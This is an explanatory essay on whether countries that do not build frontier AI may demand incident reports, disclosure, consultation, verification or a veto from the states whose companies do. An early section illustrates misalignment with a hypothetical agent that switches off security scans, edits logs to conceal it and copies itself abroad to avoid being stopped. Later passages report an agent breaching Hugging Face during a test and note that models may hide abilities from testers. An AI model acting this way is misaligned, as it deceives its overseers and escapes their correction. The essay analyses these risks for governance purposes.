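# The exposure of non-leading states to catastrophic risk from another country's frontier AI

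## Who builds frontier AI and what other countries are exposed to

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose capabilities are at or near the highest yet reached. At the end of 2026, companies in two countries build such models, the United States and China, with China some months behind. Most other governments have no say in how those companies train, test or use them, though a bad enough failure could harm people anywhere. In this debate, exposure means being open to harm from an activity that one neither carries out nor governs.

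### The builders and their regulators

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single capability score. By that score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In November 2026 the American company Anthropic set a record of 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator thezvi calls the latest frontier model (*AI #197*).

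China's developers include large technology firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Analysts disagree about how far behind they are. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models 3 per cent behind their American rivals in October 2026. That figure rests on one leaderboard, and only three of its top 15 models were Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicts that the gap will widen to as much as nine months, as Washington tightens its chip rules and American companies make it harder for rivals to train on their models' output. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch's estimate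 of seven, because Epoch dates models by public release and American companies often keep their best models in-house before releasing them. The longer estimates look sounder, since a gap of a few points on one leaderboard is weak evidence of how many months behind China is. By any of these estimates, China is close enough to count as a leading state, meaning a state whose companies build frontier models.

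The US government regulates these companies lightly. The executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to stifle the industry with burdensome rules. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and it creates no power to license models, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. Officials can still put pressure on a company. They had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners while they assessed it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. California and New York have passed their own laws on frontier models, the law firm Pillsbury notes. In Congress, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the oversight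 of such models, had not agreed on a revised text by 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. No single American institution is clearly responsible for model testing or release decisions, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes.

In China, experts seem more worried than regulators about loss of control over AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about it in a framework that the country's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025. But according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the authorities focus mainly on politically sensitive content, and proposals about loss of control are unlikely to gain much traction. A revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no legal requirement, according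 to the newsletter AI Safety in China. This may change. In June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better testing and certification systems, and Trivium China, in *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026), interprets this as preparation for controls on model releases.

Every other country is a non-leading state, including some with serious AI industries. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to South Korean science ministry figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). France has Mistral, which trains its own models, but Mistral increasingly relies on American hardware and financing and has never been at the frontier. The United Kingdom is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the British government runs the AI Security Institute,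 one of the AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI models). The institute also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science. But DeepMind's owner is American, and the institute tests other countries' models without deciding whether developers train or release them. Britain is therefore a non-leading state, though it has better information about frontier AI than most.

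Middle powers, such as Canada, Japan, Australia and Norway, are non-leading states with enough economic or diplomatic weight to influence others. None of them is likely to join the leaders soon. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries.

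### Misalignment and loss of control

Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on computers by itself, to cut its server bills. The agent works out that the nightly security scans cost money, so it switches them off and edits the logs to hide this. This is misalignment, which means an AI system is pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers did not intend. If an engineer spots the missing scans and stops the agent, the company's problem is short-lived. But suppose the agent has already copied itself to rented machines in other countries, because it cannot save any money once someone turns it off, and the engineer cannot find all the copies. This is loss of control, which means people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system.

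Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research compared existing definitions of loss of control and found that they conflict. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models allows for the possibility of recovery, while an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report described a situation with no clear path back. Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, as with human extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control follows the economic threshold that American agencies use for events of national importance. A small country should be wary of borrowing this threshold, because losses that are minor for the United States could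 be a national disaster for a country like Iceland. Stix and colleagues add that an ordinary malfunction in a system with enough access could lead to loss of control, as could misalignment.

Deliberate misuse differs from misalignment because somebody intends the harm. If a criminal had told the agent to switch off the scans, the agent would have been under his control, and police could look for him and courts could punish him. When a misaligned system causes the harm, nobody intended it, though the developer may have taken more or less care to prevent it.

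A country that relies on a foreign AI system risks losing access to it. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings recounts. Users lost access even though the models had not malfunctioned. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on a 2025 workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted, lists malicious attacks, relative economic decline and loss of control as separate risks. It is right to separate them because the remedies differ. For example, a stronger Mistral would make France less dependent on American suppliers but leave it just as exposed to an AI failure in California.

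### How a failure reaches another country

Network intrusion is the most direct route. An agent with an internet connection can attack a ministry on another continent as easily as an office next door. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The affected state may well detect a break-in, though perhaps late and without learning that an AI system was behind it. It cannot rule out break-ins without disconnecting its networks. It can defend itself with ordinary security work, but the time available for that work is shrinking. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches users. Researchers at Epoch had GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, work backwards from such fixes to the flaws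 in the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on six recent versions, without human input, for about $1,000 each. It failed to do the same with Chrome. The researchers had set the task, so the experiment shows capability, not misalignment. Mantell and Stewart report that the best downloadable models score about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier, so a frontier model can presumably do more.

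A model can also run abroad as a copy, because it is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that works wherever there are enough chips. 80,000 Hours notes that most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so copies of those models already run in other countries by design. Thieves might steal the weights of a closed model. An out-of-control system might also copy itself, a possibility that Chinese researchers have tried to quantify, according to AI Safety in China.

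Detecting such a copy is hard, because a data centre running a dangerous model looks much like one running a harmless model. A government can forbid the download, but a ban will not delete files that people already have. Defence is a little more promising, because police can enter a building on the state's own territory and switch off the machines. They cannot do this to a copy in another country, even a neighbouring one. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed ones by four months on average. A government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed American model may therefore have only about four months' warning before something similar is free to all.

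Shared software and cloud services can also spread failures across borders. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and grounded flights on several continents. That failure did not involve AI, but a model built into widely used software could fail in as many places at once. Stix and colleagues urge anyone placing AI in a high-stakes setting to work out beforehand how one failure might spread through connected systems. An affected state would detect the failure within minutes because systems would stop working, but it would need the foreign supplier to explain the cause. It can refuse to use foreign AI in some places, such as the power grid or hospitals, and it can defend itself with backups and staff who can work by hand. These measures cost money, and private firms make many of the decisions.

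Some catastrophes would not stop at national borders. The scenarios that Stix and colleagues gathered from the literature include an engineered pandemic, a grand-scale war and human extinction, though they decline to estimate how likely any of these is. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend better detection of new pathogens and limits on access to the tools of biological synthesis. Any government can take these steps at home, but it cannot keep a global catastrophe from reaching it, and there may be no national defence against an unstoppable AI system far more capable than people. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think prevention will likely require cooperation between the governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced companies. A country that bought no foreign AI and secured all its own servers would still depend on what those governments do.

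### What a foreign government sees of a model's life

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of chips, typically for months. A foreign government can follow chip shipments, new data centres and whatever the company chooses to announce, but it cannot see what the model is learning to do.

The developer then tests what the model can do, including whether it can hack, and how it behaves. American officials may get to examine the model through the voluntary scheme, and a foreign safety institute may do so if the developer invites it. Testing can itself be dangerous, and the Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies only to systems offered to third parties and excludes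 incidents during structured testing.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, without offering it to customers. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models at this stage for months, according to ChinaTalk. Foreign governments learn about this use only if the company or Washington decides to tell them, and the American government's own information is incomplete. Lau and colleagues report that a planned revision of the FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, but this is still a proposal.

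Foreign governments get their first proper look at a closed model when it is released. They can test it as any customer can, and they can apply market-access regulation, the rules a seller must meet to offer a product in a given market. The EU AI Act is the best-known example. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for some time. Any institute in the world can download an open-weight model and study its internals, but nobody can recall the model after its release.

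### Two senses of standing

Legal standing is the right to bring a claim, while political standing is a looser, recognised entitlement to demand an answer. A state can have one without the other. If an American company's AI agent broke into Norwegian hospitals' computer systems, Norway might find no court able to hear its case but could still reasonably expect the US government to answer its foreign minister.

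A legal claim would probably begin with the state of origin, meaning the state on whose territory or under whose jurisdiction the risky activity takes place. The no-harm rule requires that state to exercise due diligence, which means making reasonable efforts to prevent significant harm to other states, but not guaranteeing that none occurs.

Most exposed states have not yet been harmed, so they might want measures that apply before harm occurs. They could ask for transparency, meaning that a developer or a state discloses what it is building, the risks it has found and the incidents that have occurred. They could ask for their own institutes to test a model before its developer deploys it. Or they could ask for verification, which means checking a safety claim without relying on the word of whoever made it. Verification would be the most intrusive of the three for companies that guard their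 secrets and governments that regard AI as a strategic asset. States are free to ask for any of these, and the dispute is over what, if anything, their exposure entitles them to demand.

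## The case that exposure gives other states a right to be informed and consulted

Most people would blame a man who threw a brick off a tall building without checking the street below, even if it hit nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) uses a brick like this to show that putting people at risk raises moral questions that a calculation of probabilities cannot fully capture. Applied to frontier AI, the argument runs as follows:

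1. Nobody may impose a serious risk on other people unless those people consent to it or receive a justification that they can test.
2. Developing frontier AI imposes a serious risk on people in other countries.
3. Those people have not consented.
4. Developers, and the states that permit their work, therefore owe them a justification that they can test.
5. Ordinary people cannot do the testing themselves, so their governments may demand the information and a hearing on their behalf.

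This is a claim to political standing, so it does not depend on the no-harm rule.

### Consent and justification

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that each person has a prima facie right (one that holds unless something outweighs it) not to be put at risk by others. The right is often outweighed, because otherwise any resident could stop everyone else from driving through town. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses reciprocity to explain when this happens. On his view, a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all get to drive.

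Frontier AI doesn't fit the idea of a mutual exchange of risks well, since Kenya builds no frontier model that could endanger Californians in return. A defender of the developers could reply that Kenyans might get a different benefit in exchange, such as better medicine from American AI. But Kenya would need to know the size of the risk to judge whether that exchange was fair, and the developer holds much of the evidence, so even on this defence Kenya has reason to ask for disclosure.

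Under the first premise, a justification can take the place of consent, because universal consent is unworkable. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump an opening bridge, saving five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing them all. Häggström points out that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, unlike the driver, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Yet Häggström does not want to extend the medical rule of informed consent to AI, because a rule that let every person refuse would stop any project that affected many people. He wants collective democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue. But an American election would not consult Norwegians. Requiring a justification that foreigners can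 test is less demanding, and it fits Häggström's view that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

Häggström puts the risk well into double-digit percentages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of human extinction for the sake of AI's benefits, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". He regards the number as a matter of individual judgement, so it is hard to see why an executive in California should choose it for a fisherman in Iceland. Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. At 2 per cent per release, extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 releases. A government that accepted the risk from one model would therefore still have reason to ask about the next.

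The second premise does not need proof, so it can stand even though nobody can refute a sceptic who puts the risk far lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the evidence scientists need before they accept a claim from the evidence that justifies a precaution. An airline should delay a flight if it suspects a serious engine fault, even if the engine later turns out to be fine. It takes even less evidence to justify asking to see the inspection report.

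### The all-affected principle

A second argument for the same conclusion comes from the all-affected principle in democratic theory, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle*, by Fung and Gray, introduces the idea with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. The countries that are harmed have no say in the decision, so they send spies and, in one case, soldiers. Other countries would be in much the same position if a data centre in Texas trained a dangerous model.

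The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle an especially broad form in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A group cannot tell whom its decision will affect until it has decided, and what it decides depends on who votes. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. That means almost everybody, and in *Democratically Binding* (2011) he accepts that, ideally, a single worldwide electorate would vote on everything. He grants that this may be politically impossible, and even undesirable while people's sympathy for strangers is so limited.

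If the all-affected principle gives everyone affected by a decision a vote on it, it is too broad to support an argument about AI. It would also give Norwegians a vote on parking in San Francisco. But the principle has weaker versions. Fung and Gray note that influence can mean a right to speak, or a duty on the decision-maker to review the effects on outsiders, and that it can vary with how much a person has at stake. They also describe using the principle as a "tripwire": if a decision harms important interests of people who have no influence over it, somebody should investigate. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz criticizes the principle, which she defines as a right to take part in the decision. She distinguishes it from broader ideas, such as having one's interests considered or getting a chance to plead one's case. Consultation requires only the broader ideas.

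Someone who rejects the principle altogether could still support the demand for information. The article *Defining the demos* opposes giving outsiders a vote but proposes limits on what a people may do to them, much as we limit an individual's freedom to injure others.

### Why a builder might take a risk that the world would refuse

An externality is a loss that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI catastrophe would cause a worldwide loss of 1,000 units, and that the builder's people would bear 4 per cent of it, roughly the American share of the world's population. If the probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the builder's expected loss (the probability times the loss) is 0.05 × 40 = 2, and everyone else's is 0.05 × 960 = 48. If the builder also gains 10 from the project, it has an expected net gain of 8, while the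 world as a whole has an expected net loss of 40.

The builder would go ahead at any probability below 25 per cent (10 ÷ 40). Someone who counted every country's losses equally would refuse at any probability above 1 per cent (10 ÷ 1,000). At probabilities between those two figures, an honest and well-informed builder can still take a risk that the world should refuse.

The result changes if other countries also benefit. The table keeps the probability at 5 per cent and the builder's gain at 10.

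| Benefit to other countries | Builder's net gain | Other countries' net gain | World's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8 | −48 | −40 |
| 30 | +8 | −18 | −10 |
| 44 | +8 | −4 | +4 |
| 60 | +8 | +12 | +20 |

With a benefit of 44, the world gains overall but other countries still lose, so the builder could pay them 5 and leave both sides better off. With a benefit of 60, a foreign government that trusted the figures should want the project to go ahead. It would still have good reason to check them, because if the probability of catastrophe were 7 per cent, the other countries would have a net loss of about 7. The totals also don't show which countries share the risk but get little of the benefit.

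The builder may also value its own survival far more than these sums reflect. If its people weigh their own destruction ten times as heavily, their expected loss rises from 2 to 20 and they abandon the project, which protects everyone else too. This is the best reason to trust a builder's own caution. At a probability of 2 per cent, however, the builder's weighted loss is only 8, less than its gain of 10, so it goes ahead while other countries expect to lose about 19. Competition weakens the restraint further. If a rival's project already carries a 4 per cent risk and the builder's own adds one percentage point, going ahead adds only 4 to the builder's weighted loss, for the same gain of 10. A builder that wrongly thinks the risk is close to zero will not be cautious however much it values survival.

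Expected values cannot determine what anyone has a right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a reasonable person might prefer a one-in-1,000 chance of one death to a one-in-100,000 chance of fifty, although the second means fewer expected deaths. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure very seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses. The expected-value calculations still show that a builder's self-interest protects foreigners poorly, which strengthens the case for letting them check.

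### The ladder of demands

A government could ask for anything from notification after an accident to the power to stop a project, but greater demands require more justification.

The smallest demand is to be told about incidents. If a model broke out of a test and attacked outside systems, the developer or its government would tell the states that the attack may have reached. To justify this demand, a state needs to show only that such an incident could harm its people and that a warning would help limit the damage, not that the developer was careless. Some states would struggle to act on a warning, though. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* cites a count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

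Disclosure happens before anything has gone wrong, and it also covers models that a developer uses only internally. A state that asks for this information has to explain how it would use it, for example to secure hospital networks before a release, and why the benefit outweighs the risk of sharing it. Details of an unpatched software flaw could help criminals, so a request for a summary of the risks is easier to justify than a request for the full test results.

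Consultation lets a foreign government object before a decision is made and requires the other side to reply with reasons. It is justified because people who bear a risk deserve to have their interests considered, a claim supported by both the risk argument and the weaker versions of the all-affected principle. Usefulness alone would not justify consultation, since a developer might learn nothing from it.

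A state that asks for independent verification needs a reason not to rely on the developer's word. The calculation provides one, because a builder that profits at a 5 per cent risk has a motive to report a much smaller figure. Häggström gives another reason, which applies even to honest developers. Tests cannot cover every situation a model will meet, and a capable model may hide its abilities from its testers. Foreign inspectors would face the same problems, so their approval would not prove a model safe. The state must also show that its inspectors can protect the developer's secrets.

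A right to veto a project goes much further than a right to be told about it. The case for notice holds even if the project is a good one, whereas a government that wants a veto must show that it may stop the project against the wishes of everyone who would gain from it. An unnecessary veto could also deprive people of a cure for a disease, which is far worse than the little time an official might waste on an unnecessary warning. And if every state had a veto, any one of them could stop any project, just as one resident could ban driving if every resident had a veto over it. Giving the veto to a majority of states would avoid this deadlock, but it would require an institution with the authority to decide for everyone, and the case for sharing information is not enough to establish that authority.

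Supporters of a veto can reply that extinction is irreversible and nobody can compensate the dead, so consultation is worth little if the developer then goes ahead anyway. This objection is serious, but its strength depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and exposed states do not yet have the evidence to judge that. Exposure alone does not justify halting a particular project, though disclosure and verification might produce evidence strong enough to do so.

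### How far its supporters go

Industry leaders have endorsed some of these demands, though supporting a measure as good policy does not mean accepting that other states have a right to it. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that, at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both supported a system for reporting AI incidents. Amodei also proposed systems through which states could assess frontier models and verify commitments. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of incidents and a shared way to report them. An exposed state might still prefer a recognised right, because companies can withdraw an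 offer when it becomes inconvenient.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement signed by government leaders and published by Finland's president, calls for shared incident reporting, independent evaluation and a study of an international body that could enable verification, but not for a veto. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports independent checks and cross-border incident reporting, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the same summit that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She wants the power to switch off any AI system her country buys. That would give Barbados a veto over the product's use there, but the developer could still build and use the model at home.

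Some academics go further. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP in February 2026 that governments fail in their duty if they let companies play "Russian roulette" with every human being. He wants world leaders to restrain the companies, which puts the responsibility on the governments able to do so. Häggström's demand for collective consent would let voters refuse the companies' plans. Goodin's ideal would go furthest, giving everyone in the world a vote on every issue, including AI. Even then, Norway could stop an American project only by persuading a majority of the world's voters.

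## The case against foreign oversight based on shared exposure

The US government rejects most new rules on frontier AI even when Americans propose them, so it is unlikely to welcome foreign ones. In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower development, President Donald Trump said that people were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* reports that he has also called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China. Democrats then won the midterm elections, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* says the new Congress could clash with Trump, who has opposed broad restrictions.

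### The American and Chinese positions

Trump prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI) with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to four things:

- to monitor its models during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack other systems;
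- to have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
- to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it;
- to put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results.

The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). For now the accord is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single test method. None of the four steps involves a report to any government, American or foreign. Norway might be safer if the companies keep their promises, but it would have no way to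 check whether they had.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. That position rules out a world regulator, but it doesn't obviously stop the United States from telling an ally about an accident.

China supports global AI governance in principle. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for testing based on levels of risk and for a greater voice for developing countries. It also asks suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries where they offer AI. But that passage concerns products supplied abroad, and the initiative does not provide for foreign inspection of Chinese laboratories, so a small state would gain little by quoting the passage to Beijing.

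### Objections to a foreign veto

An AI system that could kill people anywhere threatens Californians as much as Norwegians, so it is hard to say why Norway in particular should have a claim against anyone. A farmer whose land is flooded when a neighbor's dam bursts has a complaint that nobody else has, but the risk from such an AI system falls on the whole world, including the builder's own family.

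But people who share a danger may not have the same power to reduce it. Californians, unlike Norwegians, can vote for stricter laws and lobby their representatives. Nor does a developer's own exposure to a risk take away other people's right to object to it. The stronger objection is that too many states are exposed for each to have its own oversight. A company can publish one incident report for 190 governments at about the same cost as for one, but it could not work with 190 teams of inspectors, and if every government had a veto, it might never finish anything. Exposed states therefore have good reason to make their demands jointly.

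Another objection is that foreign oversight would be undemocratic. Americans can vote out the officials who decide what companies may do on American soil, but they have no such power over a foreign official such as Norway's foreign minister. If American voters want light regulation, a foreign official who overruled them would be taking a decision away from the people entitled to make it. The present administration has made its choice openly. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

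In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos asks whether the US government should also protect people in other countries. Perhaps it should, but her question will not persuade someone who thinks governments owe their first duty to their voters. A better reply is that a duty to inform foreigners leaves the decision with Americans. If the US had to tell Norway about a dangerous model, Congress would still decide what to do about it.

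Some American plans would also cover foreign developers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body, backed by Washington, that would test frontier models "no matter their country of origin", according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests could later become a condition of entering the US market. If the risk of harm entitles Americans to ask how a Chinese model behaves, it also entitles Norwegians to ask about an American one. But a country that sets conditions for entering its own market is acting within its own territory, so Hassabis's plan is no precedent for sending Norwegian inspectors to California without American consent.

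The appeal to voters is therefore an argument against a veto or inspections imposed by a foreign power, but not against requests for information or inspections under a treaty that elected representatives have approved. China holds no competitive national elections, so it cannot make this appeal and would have to rely on sovereignty alone.

Many of the countries that might complain also do business with the AI industry. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, factories in Taiwan and South Korea make the chips, and Gulf states host data centres. A critic could reasonably say that a country that shares in the profits has accepted some of the risk.

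However, it is hard to accept a risk without knowing what it is, and a supplier has more reason than most to ask, just as a company that makes aircraft parts has more reason to ask for crash reports. Countries also profit very unequally. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a joint statement by governments and companies, lists both the Netherlands and Sierra Leone among its signatories, but Sierra Leone has no company comparable to ASML. The criticism does apply to the Netherlands, which could refuse to sell the machines. Other exposed states might fairly ask the Dutch government what it is doing with that power. Being partly responsible does not remove the Dutch interest in being told about the risk, but it makes a demand for a veto less convincing.

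### The rival that escapes oversight

The objection with the most support in Washington is that oversight would slow open societies down while China carried on. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) records Meta's view that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. Even people who want to go slower share part of this worry. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei, in a post on 30 November, proposed mandatory safety tests and a government power to block unsafe models, but added that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

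Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that racing is itself dangerous, for three reasons:

1. At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States.
2. A race could start a war. Each side might fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, and might hand military decisions to machines to save time.
3. The racers may skimp on safety and lose control of the systems they build, in which case neither country wins.

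The third reason matters most here because, if the leading system escapes its developers' control, the country that built it is no better off than the country that didn't. But this reply depends on the risk of losing control being substantial. Someone who thinks it is very unlikely, and that Chinese dominance is a serious prospect, will still want to race.

How much a delay sets a developer back depends on when in the development process it occurs. If each release waits for a 30-day review and the developer trains its next model in the meantime, every American model reaches customers a month late, but the delays do not add up. The American lead then falls from Epoch's average of seven months to six. Meta's warning looks exaggerated for a review of this kind.

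A wait between generations would cut much further into the American lead. Amodei has suggested a possible pause of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to build its successor. Three such pauses would take six to nine months, about as long as the whole American lead, and could erase it if China kept going at full speed. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to learn from. Amodei also argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is plausible for one pause, but less so for a long series that only one side observes.

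The remaining argument is a good one against letting foreigners halt only American projects. Such a veto might not protect the countries that used it, since they would then be exposed to a Chinese system instead of an American one. TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how a body based in the United States would make Chinese developers submit their models. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but they are interpreting Beijing's intentions, which could change. Exposed states should put the same questions to both leading states. An incident report, however, does not delay anyone by a month, and it can be sent after the event.

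### Objections to sharing information

A sceptic about the risk may deny that a government can even ask what is going on, which the earlier objections allow. Amodei has warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the network through a botnet (a collection of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) fairly objects that the incident happened during a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off, and that Amodei does not explain how he gets from that test to his forecast. If an unexplained forecast were enough to justify a demand, a government could ask to see inside any foreign laboratory that frightened it, including those that study viruses or design new chemicals.

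Insiders' estimates of the risk are worth taking seriously, but they are personal judgements rather than measurements and do not settle the matter. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. TheWrap reports that an Anthropic employee put the chance that AI could "kill us all" within the decade above 10 per cent.

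The best reply is that some demands are justified at lower probabilities of catastrophe than others. Suppose again that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and that stopping a project would remove the danger but lose 50 units of benefits. Stopping it makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is above 5 per cent (50 ÷ 1,000). Now suppose that a disclosure rule would impose a burden of 0.1 units and help governments prevent 2 per cent of the harm, or 20 units. The rule is worth having at any probability above 0.5 per cent (0.1 ÷ 20). Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should therefore oppose the veto and support disclosure. Someone who puts it at one in 10,000 should oppose both, but might still want to be told about break-ins, which have already happened.

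The US government has itself acted without waiting for agreement on how likely a catastrophe is. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House staffer, describes a leaked draft order that called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion". About seven months later, the administration was holding back models from Anthropic and OpenAI over security fears. Investors also don't have to prove how likely a harm is before they are warned about it. Common Dreams cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft prospectus warns them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers include such warnings partly to avoid lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of how large the risk is. But if shareholders should be warned because they might lose their savings, the same reasoning applies to foreigners who might lose their lives.

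The sceptic is right that a demand for oversight needs a limit. Exposed states could set one by restricting their requests to specific cases, such as when an agent has attacked outside systems or a developer's own tests rate a model as dangerous. This would exclude most AI research and the virus laboratories. Dangerous models could still go undetected if their developers test badly or report dishonestly. Preventing that requires verification, which is harder to justify to a sceptic.

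A more concrete worry is that a dishonest inspector could copy a model's weights, so an inspection could increase the exposure it was supposed to reduce. The US government's June restrictions on two Anthropic models applied even to the company's non-citizen employees, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). The administration that imposed those restrictions would be unlikely to give officials from 20 other governments access to such models.

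Most requests for information, however, do not require access to the weights. To warn a hospital abroad, a company needs to say what its agent did, when, and to which systems. An outside tester can send questions to a model over a secure connection while the weights stay where they are. Amodei has also promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. In principle, the companies could give a carefully vetted foreign evaluator the same access.

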